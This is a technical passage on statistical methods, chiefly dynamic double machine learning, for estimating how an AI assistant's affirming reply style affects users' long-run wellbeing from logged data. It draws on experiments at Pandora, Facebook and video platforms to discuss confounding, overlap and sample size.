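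Past experiments can't fully make up for the delay, because companies tend to stop tests with very large effects, good or bad. Kohavi and colleagues recommend stopping when a result is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This protects users, but it leaves companies with more long-run data on changes that helped than on changes that hurt. Sigerson and colleagues note that relying on these data requires assuming that a surrogate works equally well for both kinds of change. This is a serious gap when the goal is to predict harm.

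### Why biased surrogates remain in use

Given these difficulties, the participants did not reject surrogates from observational data. Two organisations reported that effects on such surrogates were highly correlated with long-term effects and would generally have led to the same launch decisions. A biased surrogate can still be useful for these decisions. One that doubles every effect, for example, still gets every sign right and ranks competing versions correctly. Sigerson and colleagues add that checks on surrogates often have too little statistical power to detect when one fails.

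They also found that it is often hard to build a complicated index that improves on an *autosurrogate*, an early measurement of the long-run outcome itself. People who make launch decisions want to know why a predicted effect has changed, and this is much easier to explain with one familiar measure than with a model that combines many. For the company, the autosurrogate would be the week-4 wellbeing questionnaire, which is a better starting point than a model based on visits and topics of conversation.

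The practical argument for surrogates is speed. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company relying on two-week predictions would need about 53% more experiments to achieve the same gains as with two-month tests, because the predictions miss about a third of the good changes. Shorter tests could increase its capacity for experiments by up to 300%, which would more than make up for the missed changes. This works because a company that misses one improvement can find another. It can't make up for a harmful launch in the same way, because an improvement for other users doesn't help the person who has lost touch with her sister. The Netflix predictions never favoured a significantly harmful version, but they concerned recommendations over two months, and Netflix measured the harm in the same outcome it used to make the predictions.

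## Whether logs can separate the system's effect from the user's circumstances

The usual objection to logs is that people who received more affirming replies may have been worse off to begin with. This can be a bigger problem when a company evaluates the effect of how much people use an assistant than when it evaluates the effect of the assistant's replies. People choose how much to use an assistant, often for reasons that no log contains. But the replies depend only on the software's inputs, so a company that has recorded all of those inputs has everything about the user that could have influenced the replies.

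### How much people use an assistant

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, and let participants decide how long to talk. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and time spent with other people, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

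Heavy users may have differed from light users to begin with. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were on the first day, but that can't account for what happened afterwards. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also end the month lonelier, even if the chatbot has no effect on her.

The trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, either. People used them for only about five minutes a day on average, and since every group had a chatbot, the trial couldn't measure the effect of having one. In a larger experiment reported by Fortune (2026), researchers in the economics network CESifo asked a random half of 12,365 French adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the others carried on as normal. They found that these conversations may leave people lonelier, even though people thought they went better than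 they would have with a human. Some of the association between heavy use and loneliness could therefore be causal, but ordinary usage data can't show how much.

The difficulty is clearer in a longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. It surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The two directions therefore appeared on different measures, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses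 exploratory.

If loneliness and chatbot use each affect the other, usage data contain the same feedback as the haemoglobin example, where earlier doses changed the measurement that determined later ones. Dynamic DML can handle this feedback if the data include loneliness before each change in use. Four surveys a year are too few for that, because a bad month between two surveys could raise both a person's chatbot use and her loneliness at the next survey, and it would look as if the chatbot had made her lonelier.

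### What the assistant replies

Let X be everything the model receives before it writes a reply: the conversation so far, the company's instructions, the user's settings and any notes from earlier conversations. How affirming the reply is can then be written as

T = f(X, noise),

where the model version determines f, and the noise comes from the random choice of words. A divorce can change X, because the user may mention it or change a setting. It can't change the noise. So if two users have the same X and one gets a more affirming reply, the difference is due to chance. The same holds at the next message, with a longer X. This is sequential exogeneity, and here it follows from how the software works.

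A divorce may lead some people to turn on the supportive-tone setting. The analyst doesn't need to know about the divorce if she includes the setting in the user state and compares people with the same setting and the same conversation. Among those people, a divorce may still make some feel worse, but it doesn't make an affirming reply more likely.

If an affirming reply brings a user back more often and the extra use makes her lonelier, the added loneliness is part of the reply's total effect. The company can estimate this total effect without knowing the effect of usage on its own, provided it doesn't adjust for usage that came after the reply.

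But a weekly measure of the assistant's behavior can still depend on how much the user writes, even if every reply is randomized. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin before each reply to decide whether to be affirming. In a normal week, a user sends 6 messages and gets about 3 affirming replies. In a week when she quarrels with her sister, she sends 30 and gets about 15. If the company defines the action as the number of affirming replies in a week, it will be correlated with quarrels. The share of affirming replies has a similar problem if the assistant is more affirming about quarrels than about recipes. The analyst can avoid both problems by comparing how affirming each reply is with the average for replies to the same input, then adding up the differences over the week.

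### Gaps in the inputs

The comparison is fair only if the analyst adjusts for the inputs the model had when it replied. For an assistant with memory, these include its saved notes about the user. If the company keeps only the latest version of the notes, nobody can reconstruct what the model received in March. A note about the user's separation may have made the March replies more affirming, but the analyst can't adjust for it if it has been overwritten. The same problem arises with settings if the log shows only their current values.

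When users can choose between models, the choice of model is as confounded as usage. If lonely people tend to pick the warmer of two models, its users will be lonelier than the other model's users to begin with. The company can record the choice and compare only people who chose the same model, so the estimate uses only the variation in replies within each model.

Retries also let the user influence the action. Suppose each reply has a 50% chance of being affirming, and people who feel low ask for another version once if the first isn't. If the log keeps only the last version, 75% of their logged replies will be affirming, compared with 50% for everyone else. The company should log every version, treating the first as the action and a request for another as one of the user's responses.

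Even if a company records everything, its analysis can discard information needed to separate the system's effect from the user's circumstances. An ordinary regression can't adjust for a year of raw text, so an analyst may replace each conversation with a few labels, such as its topic and mood. The model responded to the full text, so these labels can omit details that affected its response.

For example, suppose 20% of the conversations labelled "relationship trouble" mention a separation. The assistant gives an affirming reply in 70% of those and in 40% of the others. People going through a separation score one point lower on wellbeing a month later, and affirming replies have no effect on anyone's wellbeing. Among the users who got an affirming reply, 30% are going through a separation, compared with 11% of the rest. An analyst who adjusts only for the label will therefore wrongly conclude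 that an affirming reply lowers wellbeing by 0.19 points.

This error can also hide harm. If a safeguard limited affirming replies to 20% of the conversations that mention a separation, an affirming reply would appear to raise wellbeing by 0.14 points. A real loss of 0.10 would then look like a small gain.

The company can solve this problem without writing better labels. It can run the old version many times on each logged input and score how affirming the replies are. In the example, the average would be 70% when the user mentions a separation and 40% when she doesn't. Subtracting this average from the actual reply's score leaves only noise unrelated to the separation, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. The labels can still make the estimate more precise by helping to predict wellbeing, but the analyst no longer relies on them to remove confounding.

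This requires the company to keep the old model, its instructions and the complete inputs, including any search results or notes the software inserted. It also works only if the model's replies to the same input vary enough.

### Why orthogonality doesn't help with a missing variable

Dynamic DML does not correct for an imperfect log, although it tolerates imperfect predictions. Neyman orthogonality protects against small departures from the true nuisance functions h₀, which are the best possible predictions from the variables the analyst uses. If those variables omit a confounder, the method gives the wrong answer even with perfect predictions.

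In the separation example, the best prediction from the label alone is that 46% of replies will be affirming. A machine learning model can learn this number almost exactly. Regressing the wellbeing residuals on the action residuals then gives an effect of −0.19, when the truth is zero. In general, for a linear model with one missing variable,

bias = β × δ × σ² / λ.

Here β is the missing variable's effect on wellbeing, δ is its effect on the action, σ² is the variance of the missing variable that the recorded state doesn't predict, and λ is the residual variation in the action. The example has β = −1, δ = 0.3, σ² = 0.16 and λ = 0.248, which gives −0.19.

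The bias from poor predictions was also a product of two errors, but both shrink as the company adds users. β and δ describe people and the assistant, so they stay the same however many users the log covers. If wellbeing has a residual standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval would run from about −0.23 to −0.15 with 10,000 users, and from −0.197 to −0.189 with a million. Cross-fitting and better machine learning don't change β or δ, because they only bring the predictions closer to h₀.

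The formula implies that a missing variable causes little bias if it barely affects either the replies or wellbeing. An analyst can also work out how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a result. But λ is in the denominator, so controlling for a variable that removes random variation in the action but leaves the confounding in place increases the bias.

### Estimates from ordinary data checked against experiments

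Researchers at several platforms have estimated an effect from ordinary data and compared it with the result of an experiment. One example is the Pandora experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, reported in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Pandora randomised almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The nine treatment groups differed in the number of ad breaks per hour and ads per break, and the group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

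Goli and colleagues then tried to get the same answers from the 18 million people in the control group, who heard different amounts of advertising for ordinary reasons. A simple regression overstated how much ads reduce listening hours, with a coefficient of −3.46. Adding controls for earlier listening, age and zip code made the estimate worse, at −6.25. An instrumental variable method, which uses only the differences in ad load caused by advertisers' demand in each region and age group, was the furthest off, at −11.51.

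For a closer comparison, they followed the same listeners over 20 months, an interval they knew to use only because of the experiment. The observational estimate for listening hours was −6.63, while the experimental estimate was −2.34 for listeners who were also active at the start. For the number of days listened, the two estimates were much closer, at −2.36 and −2.12. The experiment showed that more ads lead more people to pay for the ad-free version, but the observational methods suggested that fewer would.

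Goli and colleagues think that limits on repetition explain much of the error for listening hours. Advertisers cap how often one person hears the same ad, so someone who listens all day runs out of ads. Long listening therefore lowers the number of ads per hour, and the data make it look as if fewer ads cause longer listening. Software chose every ad, but the average number of ads per hour over a month also depended on how long the person listened, just as the weekly count of affirming replies depends on how many messages the user sends. Goli and colleagues also suggest that their controls removed useful variation in advertising along with the confounding. In the formula above, that would reduce λ and increase the bias.

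Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested another method, one-step double machine learning, on 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. The experiments had a median length of 30 days and a median of about 7.4 million users. The researchers set the control groups aside and, among people eligible to see the ads, compared those who saw an ad with those who didn't. They used deep learning models to adjust for more than 5,000 features, including people's past responses to the advertiser and Facebook's prediction of how likely each person was to respond to the ad. They also tried matching people with similar predicted probabilities of seeing the ad.

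The table gives the median increase in each outcome among people who saw the ads:

| Outcome | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but its estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in about three quarters of cases. It was usually more accurate than a raw comparison of people who saw the ad with people who didn't, but in roughly a fifth of cases it was less accurate. The results were better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, but the errors were large for both kinds of campaign.

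Gordon and colleagues regard this as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". A person sees an ad only if she opens Facebook, the ad enters and wins an auction for a place on her page, and she scrolls far enough to reach it. Each auction uses current information that platforms typically don't keep for later analysis. Most of the study's 5,000 features came from the Sunday before the campaign began, while the delivery system kept updating the features it used. A company that stores only the latest version of its assistant's memory notes would have the same problem.

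One result suggests better records can help. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, who ran a separate bidding system and so had the data behind each bid. Tunuguntla accurately recovered the effect found in an experiment by using the bid as the treatment instead of whether the person saw the ad. This is much closer to what an assistant company would do if it analysed individual replies with their full inputs. But this is only one case, and Gordon and colleagues say more evidence is needed from more sophisticated platforms.

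Adjusting for a user's past behaviour can also work surprisingly well. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people on Facebook share a link because a friend has shared it. Friends often have similar interests, so someone might have shared the link anyway. In an experiment, Facebook randomly hid some friends' links. People shared a friend's link 0.130% of the time when they could see it and 0.019% of the time when it was hidden, so seeing it made them 6.8 times as likely to share it.

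Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million cases in which people simply hadn't come across the link through a friend. Without any adjustment, seeing a friend's link appeared to make people 28.5 times as likely to share it, an overestimate of 320%. They tried several sets of controls:

| Adjustment | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
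| General user characteristics and activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| General characteristics, plus earlier sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| All of these | 7.4 | less than 10% |

The full adjustment removed 97% of the bias, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Most of the improvement came from a single variable, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months. Thousands of measures of sharing from other websites were less useful than this one.

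Adjustment worked in the link study but failed for Facebook's ads. The number of variables can't explain the difference, because Gordon and colleagues had even more in the advertising study. In the link study, the main confounder was probably a lasting interest in a subject, which past sharing measures well. In the advertising study, the analysts also had a month of past responses, but much of what determined whether someone saw an ad happened during the campaign.

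For an assistant, the most useful equivalent of past sharing would be the user's earlier wellbeing scores and her earlier conversations about the same subject. These would capture a long-standing tendency to feel lonely or to quarrel with her sister, but not a separation that began last week. Eckles and Bakshy caution against relying on their result for rare or new behaviours, where past data give little information. A company worried about new troubles in users' lives would do better to rerun the old model on the full inputs, because the separation can influence the reply only if it appears in those inputs.

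The company can also check its own logs in the same way. It could randomise how affirming the replies are for a small group over a few days, estimate the effect on next-day mood, and compare the result with an estimate from everyone else's logs. If the two clearly disagreed, something would be wrong with the inputs or with the model of the effect. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because in the Pandora study the same method, applied to the same listeners, produced estimates that were nearly right for listening days but almost three times too large for listening hours.

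## Whether a detailed user state leaves enough random variation

Adjusting for more of the conversation makes sequential exogeneity more credible, but it leaves less residual variation, λ, in the assistant's replies. In the separation example, when the analyst adjusted only for the label "relationship trouble", λ was 0.248 and the estimate was wrong by 0.19 points. Adjusting for whether the user mentioned a separation removes the error and lowers λ only to 0.234, because the assistant gave both kinds of reply to both groups of users. But suppose a more predictable assistant affirms 99% of the users who mention a separation and 1% of the others. Adjusting only for the label then gives a λ of 0.16, which seems sufficient. Adjusting for the full text reduces it to 0.01, because whether the user mentioned a separation almost completely determines the reply.

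A recommender that always shows the item with the highest predicted score leaves no variation once the analyst knows its inputs. An assistant's replies are usually partly random, but how random depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Suppose one word near the start decides whether a reply is affirming, and the model picks the affirming option 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. The variance of that choice is 0.21. If the temperature is lowered to 0.2, the model picks the affirming option 98.6% of the time, and the variance falls to 0.014.

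Rerunning the old model on the logged inputs, as in the previous section, also shows how random its replies are. However much detail the analyst adds to the user state, λ for single replies can't fall below the average variance among replies to the same input, because nothing about the user predicts the model's random choice of words.

### Overlap with many variables

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies *strict overlap*, the condition that every user's probability of each action, given the recorded variables, stays above some fixed minimum. Estimators that make no assumption about the functional form of the effects need this condition to guarantee the parametric rate.

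Suppose half the users got affirming replies, the minimum probability is 10%, and the recorded variables are unrelated to each other within each group and have a variance of 1. The average difference between the two groups' means is then at most 2.67 divided by the square root of the number of variables, which is 0.27 for 100 variables and 0.027 for 10,000. The limit is so tight because small differences add up. If the groups differed by 0.1 on each of 10,000 variables, any one variable would barely help predict which replies a user got, but all of them together would predict it almost perfectly.

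The limit is much looser when the variables are strongly correlated, as many measures of the same conversation are. Extra variables also don't reduce overlap if the action depends on them only through a short summary that itself has overlap. For example, an assistant that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin has overlap however much the company records about its users. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to remove confounding, lists the limit's consequences for text as an open problem.

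The company can also use D'Amour and colleagues' results to check whether its data has enough random variation. If every user's probability of receiving the action lies between 10% and 90%, no classifier can predict the action correctly more than 90% of the time. If a classifier reaches 98% accuracy, at most a fifth of users can have probabilities in that range. The usual response is *trimming*, or dropping the users whose actions were too predictable, which here would discard at least four fifths of the data.

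Trimming also changes whose effect the company estimates. In the earlier safeguard example, the assistant endorsed vulnerable users' side of a quarrel only 2% of the time, so trimming at 10% would remove all of them. The estimate for everyone else would be +0.05, which is correct for those users but leaves out all of the harm. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this wouldn't matter if the action affected everyone equally, since the analyst could apply the result from unpredictable cases to predictable ones. Dynamic DML with a single feature relies on the same assumption.

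### How many users this takes

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the loss of 0.266 points after four weeks of the new style in the reliance example. If the assistant picks each week's style at random, independently of everything else, the theory of Lewis and Syrgkanis gives each weekly estimate a variance of σ²/(nλ), where σ² is the variance of the outcome noise and n is the number of users. The errors in different weeks are uncorrelated, so the variances add up. For m weeks and a total effect of Δ, the company needs

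n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × m × σ² / (λ × Δ²),

where 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval and 0.84 to 80% power. The table uses four weeks and a noise variance of 1. Its last column uses a total effect of 0.05, which is at the upper end of what changes in ranking typically do to wellbeing.

| How the assistant chose its style | λ | Users needed, effect of 0.266 | Users needed, effect of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
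| One coin toss per user per week | 0.25 | about 1,800 | about 50,000 |
| A fixed style for each user, replaced by a coin toss in one week out of ten | 0.0475 | about 9,300 | about 264,000 |
| A coin toss for each of 25 replies a week | 0.01 | about 44,000 | about 1.25 million |

In the last row, the action varies little between users even though every reply is as random as possible. This is because the action in this model is the average style over a week, and an average of 25 coin tosses has a variance of only 0.25/25 = 0.01, so nearly everyone gets a similar mix. If the replies also come from the low-temperature assistant described above, the company needs about 790,000 users to detect the larger effect.

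The formula leaves out chance changes in reliance after each action, and including them would raise the 1,800 to nearly 2,000. It also assumes accurate predictions, linear effects and a wellbeing score from every user. If one user in 20 answers the questionnaire, collecting the 44,000 answers requires logs from almost 900,000 people. For comparison, an experiment that gave half its users the new style for all four weeks would need about 440 people in total.

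When λ is small, errors in the predictions also cause more bias. Adding users doesn't by itself remove this bias, so the company would need better predictions as well as a bigger log. Suppose the predictions of the action and of wellbeing are each off by about 0.05, in the same cases. With λ at 0.25, this biases the last week's effect by about 0.01. With λ at 0.01, the bias is about 0.18, which is larger than any weekly effect in the example.

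### Text in the user state

An analyst can turn a conversation into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The guarantee for dynamic DML with the Lasso requires that only a few of these numbers matter.

Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) argue in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* that this assumption is unjustified for embeddings. A network's later layers can undo any rotation of the embedding, so training does not favor embeddings in which each number has its own meaning. Suppose the first number measured reliance. After a rotation, the network would work just as well, but the information about reliance would be spread across all the numbers, and the Lasso would need hundreds of coefficients instead of one. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every such rotation destroys sparsity.

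Schulte and colleagues suggest relying on low *intrinsic dimension* instead of sparsity, meaning that real texts vary in far fewer ways than the embedding has numbers. Rotating the embedding doesn't change this property, but the property isn't enough on its own. If texts vary in 30 ways, reaching the benchmark rate of n^(−1/4) would still require an implausibly smooth relation, with about 15 derivatives. They show that neural networks can reach the benchmark if the relation also has a suitably simple structure. That is more plausible than sparsity in the raw embedding, but the company would find it hard to verify.

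Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, tested embeddings on real texts with simulated actions and outcomes. They also tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts each embedding into a list of features, most of which are zero. In one test, the confounder was whether a newsgroup post was about computers, religion or something else, and the true effect was 2:

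| Adjustment | Average bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect | Treated texts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0% | all |
| Embedding, double machine learning | 0.191 | 0% | all |
| Sparse features, double machine learning | 0.054 | 0% | all |
| Sparse features, matching | 0.021 | 95% | 0.3% |
| Selected sparse features, matching | 0.027 | 77% | 4.8% |

Adjusting for the raw embedding was worse than not adjusting, in this test and in three others. Zhong and colleagues used simple linear models for the predictions, and they think more careful tuning might help. Matching on the sparse features gave reliable intervals, but only by discarding more than 99% of the treated texts. Selecting fewer features kept more texts but made the intervals less reliable.

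So the sparsity condition is implausible for ordinary text embeddings, which is another reason for the company to find the expected action by rerunning the old model instead of predicting it from the text.

### Text as the action

The reply is also text, and the analyst has to decide what counts as the action. One option is to score a few features, such as how affirming the reply is, whether it advises the user to talk to someone, and how long it is, but this ignores the rest of the reply. Suppose an affirming reply lowers wellbeing by 0.10 and advice to call a friend raises it by 0.15. The current version gives this advice in 60% of its affirming replies and 20% of its neutral ones. An analyst who scores only affirmation will estimate that it lowers wellbeing by 0.04. If the new version affirms users but never gives this advice, the true loss is 0.13 relative to the current version's neutral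 replies.

Scoring both features solves this problem and, in this example, reduces the residual variation in affirmation only from 0.25 to 0.21. With many overlapping features, the reduction can be much larger. Scoring errors can also bias the estimate. If affirming and neutral replies are equally common and a classifier mislabels 10% of them at random, the estimated effect shrinks by a fifth.

The analyst might instead want to hold the rest of the reply fixed, to separate the effect of affirmation from that of everything that comes with it. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain that adjusting for the whole reply fails because the text determines whether the reply is affirming, so the probability of affirmation is always 0 or 1 and λ is zero. Their method trains a language model to make two predictions of the outcome from each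 text, one for each value of the feature, and adjusts only for those two numbers. This drops wording that predicts the feature but has no other bearing on the outcome. In their tests, the method was much less biased than one that used only outcome predictions. However, it deals with one text and one outcome, not months of replies.

A second option is to use an embedding of the reply as the action. This keeps more of the content, but dynamic DML assumes a small, fixed number of action variables. With 768 numbers per reply and 26 weeks, the method would have to estimate almost 20,000 effects, each of which needs its own variation in the logs.

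The third option is to treat the model version as the action. The action then includes every difference between versions, and a randomised rollout provides a fair comparison. But this option can only evaluate versions that users have already had. The candidate version has zero probability in the logs, so the analyst can't infer its effects from those of earlier versions without describing all the versions by shared features.

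Shared features don't guarantee overlap either. The new version may be more affirming towards distressed users than the old one ever was, or combine affirmation with advice in a way the old one never did. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that averaging the results in one model's logs gives a severely biased estimate for a different model. It proposes training a simulator on the logs to generate what would happen under the new model. *OTROPE* (2026) instead matches unrated new replies with rated logged ones. Both approaches need logged cases that resemble the new ones. If the old version never encouraged a user to cut off her sister, a simulator's prediction of how she would be doing three months later is only a guess.

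### The health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae made the problem manageable by using very few features. In their health-coach pilot, the policy chose one of four tool options (no tool, web search, code or email) and either a concise or detailed style, for eight possible actions. They kept the language model fixed and evaluated only the rules for making these choices.

Always using a tool scored 0.304 on a weighted total (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap considerably. The result also depends on the weights, which differed between users with low and high health literacy. Always using a tool scored lower than never using one on the two measures reported without these weights, one for satisfaction and one based mainly on whether the tools worked.

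The harm to a subgroup is even less certain. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations, but Ozolcer and Bae give no interval for this estimate. The seven students were split into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one person. The 280 rated turns don't make up for the small number of users, since they all come from the same seven people. Even a simple average over seven independent users has a 95% interval of ±0.92 standard deviations.

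Ozolcer and Bae also had to estimate the logging probabilities afterwards. For tool use, the estimates differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average.

### Randomising on purpose

The most direct remedy is to add random variation. The table of sample sizes suggests randomising a user's style for a whole week at a time, and it shows that even a little randomisation helps a lot. If each user normally gets a fixed style and the company instead picks that user's style by coin toss in one week out of ten, about 470 of the 9,300 users get a different style from their usual one in any given week.

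The company shouldn't randomise everything. It has no good reason to randomise whether the assistant endorses a plan to stop taking prescribed medication, even though it then can't use the logs to estimate the effect of a version that endorses such plans.

Douglas and colleagues work out which logging policy gives the most precise estimate for a single visit with a yes-or-no outcome. If the company knows the candidate policy and how likely each action is to produce the outcome, the best logging policy chooses each action in proportion to the candidate's probability of choosing it times the square root of the probability that it produces the outcome. If the company knows neither, choosing uniformly at random gives the most precise estimate in the worst case.

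Their outcomes are desirable, such as playing a recommended song, so the most precise design also gives people more of what they like. If the outcome is harm, the same formula increases harm. Suppose an affirming reply harms 4% of users, a neutral one harms 1%, and the candidate affirms 90% of the time. The most precise logging policy would affirm about 95% of the time, exposing more people to the riskier reply than the candidate would. A company looking for harm should therefore limit the exposure first and then choose the most precise design within that limit.

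Douglas and colleagues also find that leaving some actions out of the logs can reduce the total error when data are scarce. This is risky for the same company because an action that never appears in the logs adds zero to the paper's weighting estimate. If the outcome is harm, every reply the old version never gave therefore counts as harmless.

### Checking what the logs support

Before trusting an estimate, the company can check how much of the candidate policy's behaviour the logs cover. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) proposes such a check for recommenders that draw up a shortlist and then pick an item from it. A new shortlist can include items that the old system almost never showed. CASP calculates the average squared importance weight for each candidate policy and subtracts a penalty proportional to that average from the policy's estimated value. It also reports the effective sample size,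 the largest weight and the share of the candidate's choices that fall outside the logs.

In simulations and a partly simulated test on film ratings, CASP chose better-supported policies when value and support conflicted, though not always the highest-value ones. For a company worried about harm, the report is more useful than the penalty, which mixes a lack of evidence with evidence of a bad result. If a third of the candidate policy's replies have no counterpart in the logs, the company should know that their effect is unknown.

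A log that includes some random recommendations shows how misleading data from ordinary ones can be. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) analysed KuaiRand, a public dataset from a video service that occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, the average watch ratio, which measures how much of a video people watched, was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random ones. Most of the gap remained when results were compared for the same video, so it came largely from who saw each video and when.

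Restricting the comparison to videos in both datasets kept 99.98% of the ordinary recommendations but only 76% of the random ones. An analyst who looked only at the ordinary log would have missed that the excluded videos made up about a quarter of the random recommendations.

A small amount of random data can also help correct the ordinary log. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used nine days of random recommendations to estimate a separate correction for each category of video, then applied these corrections to ordinary data from the following eight days. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they used one correction for all categories. The company could do the same by randomising its assistant's style for a small group of users and estimating a separate correction for each kind of conversation.

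## Long horizons and the single user

Six months is 26 weekly steps. Dynamic DML works backwards through them, so an error in one week's estimate can spread to the estimates for all earlier weeks, even if the replies vary at random every week. But more weeks also provide more data on each person, so a company might hope to estimate the effect on a single user from her own history.

### How errors grow with the number of steps

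Theorem 3 of Lewis and Syrgkanis limits this growth using a number they call κ (kappa), which measures how strongly the random part of one action carries over into later actions. With one kind of action, it is

κ = the largest value, over all weeks t, of (2/λ) × Σ | average covariance of T(t) and T(j) given X(t) |,

where the sum runs over all weeks j after t. Suppose chance makes the assistant more affirming this week, the user comes to rely on it more, and the assistant responds by being more affirming next week too. The two actions then move together, and an error about next week's effect leaks into the estimate for this week. If chance variation in one week has no influence on later replies, κ is zero.

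Let e be the limit on the error that a single step would have on its own. The limit for the last week is e, for the week before it e + κe, and for the week before that e + κe + κ²e. For the first of m weeks, the sum is

e × (κ^m − 1)/(κ − 1).

Over 12 weeks this factor is about 2 if κ is 0.5 and about 257 if κ is 1.5. The limit grows exponentially with the number of weeks when κ is above 1. When κ is below 1, the factor levels off, but the limit still grows, though only polynomially, because e rises with m. The confidence intervals in Theorem 4 don't show this difference because the theorem keeps the number of weeks fixed while the number of users grows.

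In the reliance example, suppose the assistant becomes more affirming by 0.2 for each point of reliance. An extra unit of affirmation raises reliance by 0.5, which raises the next week's affirmation by 0.1. The assistant's response also makes reliance last longer, so that 90% of it carries over each week instead of 80%. Over 12 weeks κ is then about 1.37 and the factor about 117. Over 26 weeks the factor is about 11 million. (The published formula for κ under a linear logging policy has one power of the carry-over too many, and would give 1.24 and 49 for the 12 weeks.)

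Lewis and Syrgkanis expect κ to be small when the user's state is stable. The state in this example is stable, since any rise in reliance fades by a tenth each week, yet κ is above 1. Personalisation can therefore make the guarantee useless even in a stable system.

The guarantee is only an upper limit, however. For this model, the variance formula in Theorem 4 gives the actual standard error in large samples, provided the predictions are accurate. The last column of the table shows it for the total effect of 12 affirming weeks, relative to an assistant that ignores reliance:

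| Response to one point of reliance | κ | Factor in the limit | Relative standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 less affirming | 0.65 | 2.9 | 1.31 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 more affirming | 1.37 | 117 | 0.71 |

The version with by far the worst guarantee gives the most precise estimate. An assistant that affirms reliant users more produces more people with long affirming runs, and the company needs those people to estimate the effect of a long run. Errors in the weekly effects also partly cancel when added up, while the theorem allows for all of them reinforcing each other. A company with a κ above 1 should therefore still compute the interval, but check it on simulated data with the same number of users and weeks before trusting it.

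### One user followed for years

All of this assumes many users with fairly short histories. Lewis and Syrgkanis also give a version, their Algorithm 2, for one unit with a long history:

1. Cut the series into blocks of m steps, where m is the longest delay of interest. Call the number of blocks B.
2. For each block in the second half of the series, fit the prediction models on all earlier blocks and compute the residuals for this one. The models never use data from the future.
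3. Treat these later blocks as if they were separate users, and work backwards from the last step as before.

The blocks are not independent, because a user starts each one in the state where she ended the last. But if training uses only data from before a block, the random part of that block's actions still averages zero given everything that happened earlier, so a central limit theorem for sequences with this property applies.

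Under Theorem 5, the estimates are approximately normal, with errors that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of B/2. The theorem assumes that the linear model holds with the same coefficients throughout, and that logged actions consist of a predictable part plus independent noise. The prediction errors must also shrink quickly, and the blocks must stay short compared with the number of blocks. If κ is well below 1, the condition on block length is that m³ log(dm)/√B goes to zero, where d is the number of kinds of action. The definition of κ in Theorem 5 omits the factor of 2, so the assistant above with a κ of 1.37 would have a κ of 0.69 here, and it would stay below 1 for blocks of any length.

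Suppose the woman who brings her quarrels to the assistant also gives it a wellbeing score every day for three years. Each morning the assistant tosses a coin to choose between an affirming and a neutral style, which makes λ 0.25, and her scores have a noise variance of 1. Seven-day blocks give 156 blocks, of which 78 count towards the estimate. The standard error of one day's effect is then

√(1 / (78 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.23.

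Thirty-day blocks leave only 18 blocks for the estimate, and the standard error is about 0.47. An effect of 0.1 would be too small to detect reliably with either block length. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with seven-day blocks, the company would need about 120 years of her scores. Theorem 5 might not apply to her three years of scores, because the quantity it needs to be close to zero is about 53 for seven-day blocks and about 15,000 for thirty-day blocks.

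Algorithm 2 uses only the last score in each block, which wastes much of the data. With overlapping windows, every day could be the end of a seven-day window, which would reduce the 120 years to about 17. If the company also knows the coin-toss probabilities, it can use nearly all of the series for the estimate instead of half, and would need about nine years. Theorem 5 doesn't cover overlapping windows, so using them would require a separate proof.

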